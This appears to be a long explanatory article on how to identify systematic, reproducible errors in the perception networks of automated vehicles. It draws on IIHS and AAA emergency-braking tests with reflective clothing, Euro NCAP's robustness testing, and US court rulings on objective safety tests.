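# Finding systematic and reproducible errors in perception networks through testing

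## What makes an error systematic and a test unambiguous

A perception network is a neural network that turns data from a camera, radar or lidar (a laser scanner) into information about a vehicle's surroundings, such as where the pedestrians are and which parts of an image show road. Automated vehicles and emergency braking systems act on this information, so if the network misses a pedestrian, the vehicle may not brake. Every perception network makes errors. Some are scattered over the test data without any visible pattern, while others recur whenever a particular condition holds, such as when a pedestrian wears dark clothing at night. The recurring errors matter most for safety because every vehicle that runs the same software has the same weakness. To find them, testers need a definition of "recurring" that they can check against data, and tests whose failures can be interpreted in only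 one way.

### What the network outputs and how testers score it

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and attaches a class, such as "pedestrian", usually with a confidence value. A segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel. Testers score either kind of network by comparing its output with a ground truth, which in most datasets consists of boxes or outlines that people have drawn by hand.

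Testers usually measure agreement with intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that the predicted and true objects share divided by the area they cover together. IoU ranges from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect fit). Suppose the true box around a pedestrian is 100 pixels wide and 200 tall, and the network draws a box of the same size 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 80 × 200 = 16,000 pixels and together cover 24,000, so the IoU is 0.67. Testers count a prediction as a hit if its IoU reaches a threshold they have set. This prediction is a hit at a threshold of 0.5, but at 0.7 it counts as two errors, a miss (the true pedestrian has no matching box) and a false alarm (the predicted box has no matching pedestrian).

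Besides misses and false alarms, *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (2020) lists wrong size or position, unreliable confidence values and late outputs as errors. It uses "error" for a fault in the network's output and "failure" for a fault in the whole vehicle's behavior, such as braking for no reason, and many errors never lead to a failure.

The ground truth can be wrong too. In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues at Bosch (2024) point out that poor labels can make a network look better or worse than it is. They also criticize averages such as the mean IoU or the overall miss rate, because a large number of easy cases can hide the hard ones. Lamarr Institute's *An Approach to Granular Testing of Deep Neural Networks* gives the example of a pedestrian model whose respectable average IoU of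 80 percent hides consistently worse performance on pedestrians with dark skin.

### Why "random" does not mean "unrepeatable"

A trained network that no longer learns in use is a fixed function, as Pai (2025) notes in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*. If it misses the pedestrian in an image today, it will miss the pedestrian in the identical image tomorrow. For most networks in vehicles, a miss rate of 5 percent therefore doesn't mean that chance decides the result for each pedestrian. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) add in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* that the software must be in the same state, which matters for any network that carries information over from earlier frames. There are small exceptions in practice, since some graphics processors add numbers in a varying order, which can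 change the result of a borderline detection. But the rule holds well enough that being able to replay a failure is a poor test of whether it was random.

The chance lies in the inputs. Pai writes the probability of failure as

P(failure) = Σ 1(x) · P(x),

where the sum runs over all possible inputs x, P(x) is how often x turns up in use, and 1(x) equals 1 if the network gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right. Every term 1(x) is settled once training ends. What varies is which inputs the world supplies. A miss rate therefore belongs to a network together with a mix of inputs, and the rate can double in a different season or city while the network stays exactly as it was.

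Safety engineers use the same words in another sense, which causes much confusion. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), known as ISO 26262, covers systematic failures and random hardware failures, and *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) reproduces its definitions. A random hardware failure can occur unpredictably during the life of a part and follows a probability distribution. For example, a stray particle might flip a bit in a chip. A systematic failure is "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", and only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the documentation can remove it. A new copy of faulty software has the same fault, so for software design the standard considers only systematic failures.

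By that definition, every miss of a fixed network would be systematic, including those in which nobody can find a pattern. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (2021) draws this inference from IEC 61508, the general standard from which ISO 26262 derives, while noting that the standard is not explicit about machine learning. The white paper disagrees, holding that machine-learning models are stochastic by nature and so subject to random errors as well. Much of the disagreement goes away if one specifies where chance enters. Chance affects training, through the starting weights and the sample of data, and it affects which inputs arrive on the road, but it typically does not affect a finished network's output for a given image.

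A more practical dispute is whether failure rates suit software at all. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that they do not, because a rate borrowed from hardware practice does not uncover the design problems behind systematic failures. Kläs and colleagues reply, in effect, that some systematic faults will always remain in a trained component, and that it is reasonable to estimate how often use will trigger them. Both points seem right, since a miss rate of 5 percent is worth knowing but does not show where the misses occur.

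Testers of perception networks need a narrower meaning of "systematic error" than ISO's. Here, a systematic error occurs far more often than average whenever a describable condition holds, and a random error follows no known describable condition. The second definition depends on what people know, so an error classed as random can become systematic when someone notices, for example, that all the missed pedestrians were carrying umbrellas.

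### Error slices

A slice is a subset of test data that shares a stated property, such as pedestrians at night in dark clothing. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, give a formal condition for calling one an error slice. Let the loss be a number that measures how wrong the network is on one input, and let the risk be the average loss. For a fixed network, a slice S is an error slice if

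risk within S > risk over all data + ε,

where ε is a margin that the tester chooses, and if S is also as coherent as possible, so that a person can interpret it. The data must be data on which the network did not train, since a network often fits its training data almost perfectly and makes few informative mistakes there.

The inequality is easy to satisfy by grouping every failure into one slice. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, the risk in this slice is 1, the maximum. But "the pedestrians whom the network missed" can be identified only after running the network, so the description doesn't help predict the next miss or determine what to repair. Coherence, the other half of the condition, excludes this slice but is harder to measure. Yu and colleagues propose a numerical measure based on how closely the members of a slice resemble one another.

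They also show the difference on real driving images. They trained the YOLOv7 detector on BDD100K, a large collection of road scenes, and scored it by average precision, which rewards a detector for finding objects with few false alarms. For pedestrians, it reached 71.4 percent overall and 53.8 percent in the slice their algorithm picked out. Images drawn at random from that slice were all night scenes. When they drew instead from the images with the highest loss, they could hardly see any common pattern. The gap of almost 18 points reflects how the slice was selected as well as the effect of darkness, because the algorithm selected for high loss as well as resemblance, so night scenes that the detector handled well were less likely to enter the slice.

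Suppose a test set contains 10,000 pedestrians and the network misses 500 of them, or 5 percent. Of the 10,000 pedestrians, 400 share a property, such as pushing a bicycle. At the average rate, the network would miss 20 of these 400, but it misses 160.

The network misses 160 of the 400 people pushing bicycles. That is 40 percent, eight times the average, compared with 3.5 percent for the other 9,600 people. Chance is not a plausible explanation. If misses were independent of bicycles, the count among the 400 would typically differ from the expected 20 by about 4, but it differs by 140. The slice meets the formal condition for any margin ε below 35 percentage points, and an observer can tell whether someone is pushing a bicycle without using the network.

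The network still detects 240 of the 400 people with bicycles, so a systematic error need not occur every time. The 340 misses among other pedestrians count as random only until someone finds a property that groups them. The overall miss rate depends heavily on the share of people with bicycles in the test set, which is 4 percent here. In a university town where they made up 20 percent, the same network would miss nearly 11 percent of all pedestrians.

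A high error rate is weaker evidence of a systematic error when the slice is small. If only ten people in the test set were using crutches and the network missed two of them, the miss rate would be 20 percent, four times the average of 5 percent. But even if the true rate for people on crutches were 5 percent, the network would miss two or more out of ten about 9 percent of the time. A tester who checks fifty properties with ten people each should expect several to look this bad by chance.

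Even a large and well-attested slice identifies a condition without establishing the cause of the errors. For example, people pushing bicycles may also be nearer the kerb or half hidden behind the frame. Researchers at the Lamarr Institute moved a simulated pedestrian around one scene and scored the network at each position. The score fell with distance, as they expected, but the pattern was not symmetric, so something besides distance also affected the score. They note that low scores can come from several features acting together, such as location, contrast and occlusion. One remedy is a matched comparison, in which testers pair each object in one slice with the most similar object in another and then compare the two slices.

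### Why ten frames are not ten chances

A camera delivers many frames each second, so a network that misses a pedestrian in one frame can still detect them in the next. At a miss rate of 5 percent, if each frame were an independent trial, the probability of ten misses in a row would be 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion.

For a person pushing a bicycle, the miss rate is 40 percent. If frames were independent, the probability of missing the person in ten successive frames would be 0.4 to the tenth power, or about one in 9,500, which is already about a billion times worse. But successive frames are not independent, because they show the same person with the same bicycle in the same light. In the extreme case, the frames are practically identical and a fixed network gives the same answer ten times, so the probability of missing the person in all ten is also 40 percent.

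Real sequences fall somewhere between these two figures. The vehicle gets closer, the person turns, and, as Abrecht and colleagues describe, a network may detect an object only sporadically even when the input barely changes from frame to frame. This instability is a nuisance for downstream software, but it means that a few hits may get through. The number of hits has to be measured because it can't be determined from the single-frame miss rate.

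The safety calculation in Pai's paper depends on errors being independent across images. The paper concerns a system that warns pilots of "No Entry" signs while an aircraft taxis. The network examines twelve images, and a later step confirms the sign if at least six of them contain a detection. The safety target allows the system to overlook a sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. With independent images and the permitted miss rate of 10 percent per image, the probability of seven or more misses is about 1 in 20,000, which meets the target. Pai states the assumption of independence and offers a justification for it. If all twelve images instead succeeded or failed together, the probability of overlooking the sign would be 10 percent, 500 times the target. If some condition, such as low sun behind the sign, raised the miss rate to 40 percent, that probability would be 16 percent with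 independent images and 40 percent if all twelve succeeded or failed together.

ISO 26262 calls the corresponding problem among components a common cause failure, in which one event or root cause makes two or more elements fail. The same reasoning applies over a longer period to whole journeys. According to the Lamarr article, statistical tests usually assume independently sampled data, but the real world is consistent over time, so a network that is weak in one scene will probably be weak in later scenes of the same kind.

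### Four things an unambiguous test fixes

Suppose a car on a test track drives into a dummy pedestrian. The network may have missed the dummy, or detected it in one frame and lost it in the next. The network may also have detected the dummy correctly, but the software that controls braking discarded the detection. Or the brakes may have been cold. The collision is consistent with all of these explanations, so an engineer who wants to repair the network learns very little from it. An unambiguous test rules out the alternatives because the testers set the input conditions, the expected output, the component under test and the pass rule before they run it.

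Pai's sign detector illustrates all four. For the input conditions, he assumes a working, calibrated camera, no other object that could be mistaken for a "No Entry" sign, and no data corruption within the system. For road vehicles, the outer limit of such conditions is the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions of road, weather, light and traffic in which a system is meant to work. A miss outside the ODD is a different finding from a miss inside it. No description specifies every pixel, as Abrecht and colleagues stress, so testers can fix only the conditions they have reason to think relevant, and should record the rest.

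The expected output is a correct box with the correct label on every image that contains the sign, and anything else counts as a miss. The expected output can be hard to define for pedestrians. If a parked van hides all but a person's shoes, testers have to decide beforehand whether the network should find that person; otherwise they will be tempted to decide after seeing the result.

Pai adapts an earlier design but defines the component under test differently. In that design, the confirmation step, which looks for six detections in twelve, was part of the braking controller. Pai counts it as part of the machine-learning component. The same missing alert would therefore be a controller fault under the first definition and a fault of the learned component under the second. When the question concerns the perception network, the clearest choice of component is the fixed, trained network, with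 its output recorded before any other software alters it.

The pass rule determines whether the outputs pass the test. For one sign, six detections out of twelve is such a rule. Kläs and colleagues work out a rule for a whole test set. Their component recognises stop signs on public streets in Germany. The probability that it reports "no stop sign" where there is one, without marking the answer as doubtful, must be below 0.002, and they require 99.99 percent confidence in the result. On 100,000 perfectly labelled images of stop signs, the component therefore passes only with fewer than 149 misses. The limit is lower than the 200 misses expected at a rate of 0.002 because a component with a higher rate could still produce 200 or fewer by chance.

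This rule is clear, but a network with a systematic error can still pass. If 140 of the 100,000 images showed signs half covered in snow, the network could miss every one of them, make no other mistake, and pass. Because the rule tests only average performance, testers need a separate rule for the slice of images where a systematic error occurs. A safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use) may well need both rules.

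### Four kinds of repetition

"We repeated the test and got the same result" can mean different things, some of which have official terms in the international vocabulary of metrology maintained by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM). JCGM's *VIM3 2.15 measurement precision* defines precision as how closely repeated measurements of the same or similar objects agree under specified conditions. Repeatability is precision under the conditions in JCGM's *VIM3 2.20 repeatability condition of measurement*, which requires the same procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location, over a short period. Reproducibility, in JCGM's *VIM3 2.25 measurement reproducibility*, is precision under conditions that include different locations, operators and measuring systems. In network testing, "reproducibility" also covers agreement on new data.

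Running the same input through the same network on the same equipment checks repeatability. A fixed network should give the same answer every time. If it does not, the test is flaky, meaning that it passes on one run and fails on another although nobody deliberately changed anything. Testers need to fix this before they interpret any result. But agreement between runs is weak evidence about the kind of error, because an error that is random in the tester's sense recurs just as reliably as a systematic one when the same input is rerun. Agreement also does not show that the answer is right, since a network can miss the same pedestrian on every run.

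Testing the network on new inputs under the same condition separates the two kinds of error. In the bicycle example, the testers would collect pictures of several hundred other people pushing bicycles and count the misses. A miss rate near 40 percent would confirm the systematic error, while a rate near 5 percent would suggest that the first sample was unusual in some way the description left out. The new pictures also have to differ substantially from one another, because four hundred frames from one video of one cyclist are closer to a single observation than to four hundred.

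Repeating a test on a different rig or in a different simulator helps rule out errors caused by the test equipment. For example, a simulator may render bicycle wheels in a way that no camera records, and this may cause the network to miss the bicycles. Every new scene from that simulator would then repeat the error, and testers could mistake a fault in the simulator for one in the network. If the network also misses bicycles in a second simulator, or real bicycles on a track, the rendering is much less likely to be the cause.

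To check whether an error survives retraining, engineers train the network again, from different starting weights or on a different sample of data, and test it on the same slice. If the new network misses the same people, the weakness probably comes from the data, the design or the difficulty of the task, and another round of training will not remove it. If the new network detects them, the weakness was specific to the original weights, and any car running that version still has it. Abrecht and colleagues warn that two networks can score equally well and still have completely different hidden weaknesses. An unchanged average score after a software update is therefore poor evidence that earlier findings about slices still hold.

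A report of a reproduced error conveys little unless it specifies which of these repetitions took place. In a note to its definition of reproducibility conditions, JCGM says that a specification should give, as far as practical, the conditions that changed and those that stayed the same.

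## Emergency braking and pedestrians in reflective clothing

Automatic emergency braking applies a car's brakes when its sensors and software detect an imminent collision and the driver does not react in time. Earlier research at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American body funded by insurers, found that systems that respond to pedestrians cut the rate of pedestrian crashes by 27 percent, but had no such benefit on unlit roads at night. People who work on roads after dark wear retroreflective material, which sends light back toward its source, so it shines in a driver's headlights. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested at IIHS whether such clothing, or brighter street lighting, also helps the braking systems.

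### The track test

The tests used three 2023 small SUVs: a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester. Each car approached an adult-sized dummy on a crosswalk at 40 km/h (25 mph). The dummy crossed from the near or far side of the road, timed so that a car that did not brake would hit it.

Street lighting at the crosswalk averaged 0, 10 or 20 lux (a measure of the light falling on a surface). The US Federal Highway Administration recommends 20 lux. The dummy wore one of four outfits: black clothing, white clothing, black clothing with a retroreflective running jacket, or black clothing with retroreflective strips 3 cm wide on the limbs and major joints. People quickly recognize a walking person from the movement of the joints, and road workers' clothing has similarly placed strips.

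The researchers tested each car on low beams in 24 conditions, combining two crossing directions, three lighting levels and four outfits. They added two high-beam conditions, one for each direction, with the dummy in black and no street lighting. They ran up to three trials per car in each of the 26 conditions. They stopped early when a car showed a pattern of not responding, when it slowed by no more than 3 km/h in two consecutive trials, or when it slowed by at least 37 km/h in two consecutive trials.

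This produced 167 trials, of which 59 percent ended in a collision. The CR-V hit the dummy in 84 percent of its 55 trials, the CX-5 in 88 percent of 59, and the Forester in one of 53 (2 percent). IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the average reduction in speed for each combination of outfit and lighting. A value of 100 percent means the car stopped before reaching the dummy in every trial.

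| Outfit | Street lighting | CR-V | CX-5 | Forester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | None | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| Black | 10 lux | 9% | 31% | 100% |
| Black | 20 lux | 39% | 84% | 100% |
| Black, with high beams | None | 40% | 68% | 100% |
| White | None | 0% | 38% | 100% |
| White | 10 lux | 95% | 33% | 100% |
| White | 20 lux | 62% | 32% | 100% |
| Reflective jacket | None | 0% | 53% | 100% |
| Reflective jacket | 10 lux | 0% | 58% | 100% |
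| Reflective jacket | 20 lux | 0% | 62% | 100% |
| Reflective strips | None | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Reflective strips | 10 lux | 0% | 0% | 82% |
| Reflective strips | 20 lux | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Neither the CR-V nor the CX-5 slowed for the dummy with reflective strips at any level of lighting. The Forester's only collision also involved the strips. IIHS describes that run as a partial success, in which the car slowed by more than 80 percent, but the published averages suggest a worse result. Two trials in each of 26 conditions make 52, so the Forester's 53rd trial was probably a third attempt in the one condition where its results differed. The 82 percent in the table would then be the average of five trials (two from one direction and three from the other). If four were complete stops, the car slowed by only about 10 percent in the fifth. This also fits the 98 percent average that Kidd and Spivey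 report for all the Forester's trials. If the car had slowed by 82 percent in its one collision, that average would have been 99.7 percent.

Still, one failure is weak evidence. About a quarter of the Forester's trials used the strips, so a random failure would have had about a one in four chance of involving them.

### Why the pattern looks systematic

Whether the car slowed at all is a better test for systematic error than the collision rate, which is a poor guide because the CR-V and the CX-5 hit the dummy in most trials whatever it wore.

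The CX-5 never slowed for the dummy in reflective strips, but it slowed by an average of 30 to 84 percent in every other combination of outfit and lighting. The strips were the only difference between that dummy and the one in black, so this is close to a matched comparison. Adding the strips to black clothing cut the average speed reduction at 20 lux from 84 percent to zero.

The CR-V is a harder case because it did not slow for any outfit on low beams without street lighting, so those trials cannot be used to isolate the effect of the strips. At the lit crosswalk, the car slowed for the dummy in black by 9 percent at 10 lux and 39 percent at 20 lux, and for white clothing by 95 and 62 percent, but it did not slow for the reflective strips or the reflective jacket at either level. The condition that best describes the CR-V's error is therefore "retroreflective clothing under street lighting".

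That description would be wrong for the CX-5, which slowed more for the jacket than for plain black clothing at 0 and 10 lux. Both cars failed with the strips but responded differently to the jacket, so a tester who put both outfits into one "reflective clothing" slice would mix a condition that helped the CX-5 with one in which it failed.

Some of the smaller differences in the table may be noise. For example, the CR-V slowed less for white clothing at 20 lux than at 10 lux. If every condition had at least two trials, each percentage is the average of only four to six trials, so one or two unusual runs could produce a gap this large.

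### What twelve trials can establish

Kidd and Spivey used only descriptive statistics because they had few vehicles and the vehicles performed so differently. They do not give the number of trials for each outfit. However, they tested each car with the strips in six conditions (three lighting levels and two directions), and a condition ended after two consecutive trials without braking. The CR-V and the CX-5 therefore probably had twelve trials each with the strips and did not slow in any of them.

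Let p be the probability that one of these cars does not slow for the strips, and assume that p is the same in all six conditions and that the trials are independent. The probability of twelve non-responses is then p¹². If p were 0.5, this would be 1 in 4,096. To find the lowest value of p that is reasonably compatible with the result, set

p¹² = 0.05, which gives p = 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.78.

If the true probability p of a non-response were below 78 percent, twelve non-responses in twelve trials would occur less than one time in twenty, so 78 percent is the 95 percent lower confidence bound. The rule for stopping early does not change this bound, because under that rule the result requires two non-responses at the start of each of six conditions, which has probability (p²)⁶ = p¹².

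The assumption of independence matters more. Two trials in the same condition use the same dummy, clothes and track, so a fixed network may well produce the same output both times. If both trials in each condition always had the same result, there would be only six independent observations, and the bound would fall to 61 percent. For the CR-V, excluding the trials without street lighting leaves eight, which gives a bound of 69 percent even if they are all independent. All of these figures still indicate that the cars would usually fail to slow for the strips in this test.

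These results apply only to the particular CR-V and CX-5 on the track. Another CR-V with the same software would probably behave similarly, although its camera might be aligned differently or its headlights might be dirtier. The calculation provides no information about other models, and more trials would not change that, because each further trial on the same car reduces the uncertainty about that car alone. The study tested three models, and two failed. Even if IIHS had drawn the three at random, which it did not, a 95 percent confidence interval for the share of all models with this weakness would run from about 9 to 99 percent. IIHS states that it is not clear how many other systems would have trouble with the strips.

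### From the car's braking to the network's output

The test measured the whole car's behavior, so a failure to respond could have come from the camera, the perception network, or the software that tracks detections across frames, combines them with any radar data and decides whether to brake. Kidd and Spivey recorded speed, acceleration and position, and filmed the road ahead and the instrument cluster, but these recordings don't show whether the network detected the dummy.

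The comparison between outfits rules out faulty brakes as the cause of the CX-5's results, since the same car slowed by 84 percent for the dummy in black at 20 lux. It also rules out the approach speed and the dummy's path, which were the same for every outfit. The fault must lie in the stages that the dummy's appearance can affect, which leaves at least three candidates.

One possible explanation is the camera. The strips reflect the headlight beam back toward the car and may appear so bright against black clothing that the image loses detail around them. The network would then receive a poor image, and a camera that captures a wider range of brightness might help more than further training. Kidd told IIHS that the strips "probably confounded their sensors", which somewhat favors this explanation.

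Another possible cause is the network itself. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the systems may have treated the strips as separate segments rather than a complete human form. The network could then miss the dummy even in a sharp image, perhaps because its training data contained few people dressed this way. This explanation fits the CX-5, which responded to the jacket but not to the strips. It fits the CR-V less well, because a jacket covers the upper body in one continuous bright area.

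The remaining candidate is the software that combines the sensor data and decides whether to brake. Two of the three cars had radar as well as cameras, so at least one of the two that did not respond to the dummy with reflective strips had radar. Radar does not depend on visible light, and a few thin strips seem unlikely to hide a dummy from it. If the radar did detect something, the software may have required the camera to confirm that it was a pedestrian before braking hard, so braking would still have depended on the camera.

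Earlier tests in Canada illustrate that earlier detection does not always lead to better braking. Transport Canada and its contractor PMG Technologies ran more than 1,000 track tests on 13 vehicles from model years 2019 to 2021, using standard adult and child dummies with added winter clothes and accessories. They also recorded when each car warned its driver, as an indication of when it had detected the dummy. One car warned earlier than usual when the adult dummy wore a hat and dark jacket and carried a bag, but it hit the dummy in all five runs. The timing of the warnings suggested that the bag made the dummy easier to detect, whereas the collisions alone would have suggested that it made the dummy harder to detect.

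Kidd and Spivey call the cause "unclear" and conclude that either the hardware is insufficient or the detection algorithms are too brittle. An engineer with access to the car's internal data could narrow this down by saving the camera images from a failed run and passing them through the network alone. If the network detected the dummy in those images, the later software would be at fault. If it did not, the engineer could darken the strips in the images and rerun the network to see whether the strips' brightness was the problem.

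The IIHS study controlled the input conditions carefully and had a clear expected result, that the car should stop before it reaches the dummy. It tested the whole car, so it is good evidence of a systematic braking failure in two cars but weaker evidence of a systematic error in their perception networks.

### The manufacturers' replies and a test of other cars

Both manufacturers replied to Streetsblog USA's *Alarming Report Shows that Two Auto-Braking Systems Can’t See People in Reflective* (2025). Mazda said its engineers were already using the results, with particular attention to pedestrians at night. Honda promised to analyze what it called "non-standard" testing. Neither company disputed or explained the findings in its reply.

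*Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (October 2025), from the American Automobile Association (AAA), a motoring organization, is the closest thing to a repeat test. It covers four other cars, which also approached a crossing adult dummy at 40 km/h. The dummy wore either its standard clothing or a fluorescent shirt and trousers with retroreflective material (ANSI Class 3, which American roadway workers commonly wear). AAA made five valid runs with each outfit by day and five with each at night, using low beams without street lighting.

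| Car | Braked at night, standard clothing | Braked at night, high-visibility clothing | Avoided dummy at night, standard clothing | Avoided dummy at night, high-visibility clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 Honda Accord | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 2025 Toyota Camry | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 2025 Chevrolet Malibu | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| 2025 Tesla Model 3 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

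At night, the Accord did not brake in any of the five runs with the dummy in high-visibility clothing. By day it avoided the dummy in all ten runs, five in each outfit, so neither the brakes nor the clothing alone can explain the failure. The failure also required darkness, when the headlights supply most of the light. AAA's microphone recorded no warnings from the Accord in the five failed runs. A car that detects a pedestrian but does not brake might still warn the driver, so the missing warnings suggest a fault in the sensors, the network or the software that combines their data, but they don't show which.

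Five runs with each outfit are too few to rule out chance, however. The Accord braked in three of its ten night runs, all with standard clothing. If clothing made no difference, there would still be a 1 in 12 chance of all three falling in that group. With standard clothing, the Accord also braked in some runs and not in others, although AAA kept the conditions within set tolerances. Such a flaky result makes any comparison with another outfit less certain.

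At night, the four cars together avoided the dummy in 12 of 20 runs when it wore standard clothing and in 13 of 20 when it wore high-visibility clothing. These totals make high-visibility clothing appear slightly helpful and hide the problem, which is visible only when the Accord's results are examined separately.

Kidd and Spivey put reflective strips on black clothing. They thought that the bright fabric of real safety clothing might preserve the human outline and make detection easier, but they left that question for future research. In AAA's test, bright fabric did not prevent the Accord's braking system from failing. This supports the general claim that reflective clothing can defeat some braking systems. It does not reproduce the CR-V's failure or the CX-5's failure with strips on black clothing, because AAA tested neither the CR-V nor any Mazda and dressed its dummy in different clothes.

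### Standard dummies and narrow design

Kidd and Spivey also raise the standardized test dummy as a possible cause. Testing organizations and legal tests use dummies that meet detailed specifications, so that every sensor registers them as a person and every laboratory tests the same thing. In the standard IIHS test, both the adult and the child dummy wear a black shirt and blue trousers. Kidd and Spivey suggest that this uniformity may encourage manufacturers to design their software narrowly around the dummy rather than for the variety of real pedestrians.

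Adriano Palao of Euro NCAP, the European program that rates the safety of new cars, made a similar observation in Auto Express' *Euro NCAP car crash safety ratings get major four pronged shake*. He said some manufacturers had tuned their systems to do well in its tests and not on real roads, while others took a more thorough approach. The Canadian tests also fit the suggestion. Changes to the dummy's outline had the largest effect, and all five cars tested with an adult dummy with a hat, dark jacket, bag and umbrella avoided it less often than they avoided the standard dummy. Clothing color had no significant effect.

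None of this shows that designing narrowly for the standard test caused the failures with the reflective strips. The Forester had earned the highest rating in the earlier IIHS night test and also did well with unfamiliar clothing, so a car can satisfy the standard test without being designed narrowly around it. IIHS had rated the CR-V "advanced" in the same test but had not evaluated the CX-5, which had the clearest failure. To test whether narrow design was the cause, researchers would need to know what each manufacturer used to train and tune its system, or compare many cars on standard and varied dummies.

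Testing with varied clothing would expose such failures before the cars go on sale, whatever their cause. Kidd and Spivey recommend that testing organizations add it, as does AAA. IIHS has since tightened the rules for its highest award, Top Safety Pick+, which for 2026 requires a "good" rating in its pedestrian test. This raises the score a car needs but does not in itself vary what the dummy wears.

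Euro NCAP has gone further toward varied tests. In *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, Palao, Schram and colleagues describe "robustness layers", controlled changes to a standard scenario that make it more like real traffic. These layers account for about 10 percent of the score for frontal collisions, and the standard range of tests still accounts for about 80 percent. A working draft of the scheme listed reflective and dark clothing among the possible changes to the pedestrian dummy. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) sets out how laboratories check manufacturers' claims. In July 2026, its frontal-collision part had headings for speed, starting position, roadside clutter, obstructions and glare, but none for clothing.

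## The legal demand that a safety test give the same result twice

Euro NCAP can vary its tests because its ratings don't determine whether a car can be sold. A binding American safety standard has less room for variation. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 requires each standard to be practicable, to meet the need for safety and to be "stated in objective terms". Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles comply. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which writes the standards, can test the vehicles afterward, and a failure can lead to fines and recalls. A manufacturer therefore needs to know that the agency's test will give the same result as its own.

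### The airbag standard and its dummy

In 1971, NHTSA issued a version of Standard 208 that required cars to protect occupants in a crash without any action by the occupants, which in practice meant airbags. Compliance depended on readings from instruments inside a crash dummy. The standard limited chest deceleration to 60 g except for very short peaks, the load on the upper leg to 1,400 pounds, and a "severity index" for the head to 1,000. NHTSA relied on J963, a recommended practice of the Society of Automotive Engineers, for the dummy's specifications. Chrysler, Ford, American Motors, Jeep and an importers' association challenged the standard, arguing among other things that dummies built to J963 would not give consistent results.

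In *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed with the automakers about the crash-test dummy. The court read three requirements into the word "objective". A compliance test must be "capable of producing identical results when test conditions are exactly duplicated". A rational procedure must be able to demonstrate the result decisively. And compliance must depend on instrument readings, not on people's opinions.

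The court found that the dummy fell short in at least three ways. J963 allowed the neck to be very stiff, very flexible or anything in between, which changed the forces on the head. Its test of the chest's springiness was so loose that two conforming dummies could record very different decelerations. It also specified the head too loosely to ensure that the same blow would produce the same reading. The engineers responsible for J963 had called it a guide, not a rigid specification, and NHTSA had conceded that it was incomplete.

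NHTSA assured manufacturers that it would disregard a failure in its own test if the manufacturer's properly conducted test had shown a pass and the dummies had caused the difference. The court called this assurance "illusory" because agency officials, who also enforced the standard, would have to judge whether the dummies were the cause.

The court otherwise upheld most of the standard. It accepted that airbags were practicable and held that NHTSA could compel manufacturers to develop new technology. But it struck out the paragraph prescribing the J963 dummy, told NHTSA to write specifications that would give comparable results in different laboratories, and delayed the airbag requirement until a reasonable time after NHTSA had done so. The manufacturers had also alleged that the dummy predicted human injuries poorly, but the court did not decide that question. Under this ruling, objectivity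 means that tests agree with one another, so a dummy could meet the requirement while behaving quite unlike a human body.

Judge William Miller dissented on the dummy. In his view, "objective" meant only "measurable", and the limits for the head, chest and legs were measurable whatever the state of the dummy. He pointed out that the Act mentions safety standards and methods of testing compliance separately, and he would have applied the objectivity requirement only to the standards. He thought manufacturers could help develop the dummy along with the airbag, as long as NHTSA published full specifications a reasonable time before the standard took effect. He feared that the ruling would indefinitely postpone the airbag, which promised to save lives.

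Miller was right about the harm of waiting, but a numerical limit means little if the reading depends on which conforming dummy a laboratory uses. A limit of 1,000 is a different requirement for a stiff-necked dummy than for a flexible one. His point about instruments was better. Standard 208 also required the dummy to stay inside the car during a rollover, which an inspector would check by eye. Two inspectors would nearly always agree on that, so it seems excessive to rule out such a test because it uses no instrument.

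### Truck brakes and changing road surfaces

In *Paccar, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1978), the Ninth Circuit applied the same definition to a standard for trucks with air brakes. The trucks had to stop within set distances on surfaces with a given skid number, a measure of the friction between tire and road. A skid number of 75 represented a dry road and 30 a wet one. The friction of a test surface changes over time and with use, so the truck industry argued that the test was not objective.

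The court disagreed, reasoning that trucks would produce identical results on a truly identical surface. But it held that the test was not practicable. Because friction fluctuates, a manufacturer could be sure of passing only by testing on a much slicker surface than the standard specified, which meant building to a stricter requirement. NHTSA replied that it left a margin by using a stickier surface in its own tests, with a skid number of 85. The court answered that "informal assurances are not enough". It also wanted formal criteria for other details, including the time between tests and how long a wheel could lock.

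General Motors told NHTSA that similar trucks could also differ by as much as 20 percent in stopping distance because of uncontrolled variation in brake parts. Partly to allow for such variation, NHTSA had lengthened the permitted stopping distance at 60 mph in several steps, from 217 feet in its first proposal to 293 feet. The court struck down the 60 mph distances, but mainly because the antilock devices that trucks needed to meet them were unreliable. Spot checks by a trucking company and by General Motors found that 48 to 65 percent of the devices were not working properly.

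The *Paccar* ruling distinguishes two common meanings of "repeatable": that the same conditions would give the same result, and that a tester can recreate the conditions. A fixed perception network easily meets the first requirement, but the second is much harder on a track. At 45 mph, a car travels 67 cm between frames if its camera takes 30 a second, so two runs will rarely produce the same images even when the car and the dummy follow the same paths. Clouds and wind also change the images from run to run.

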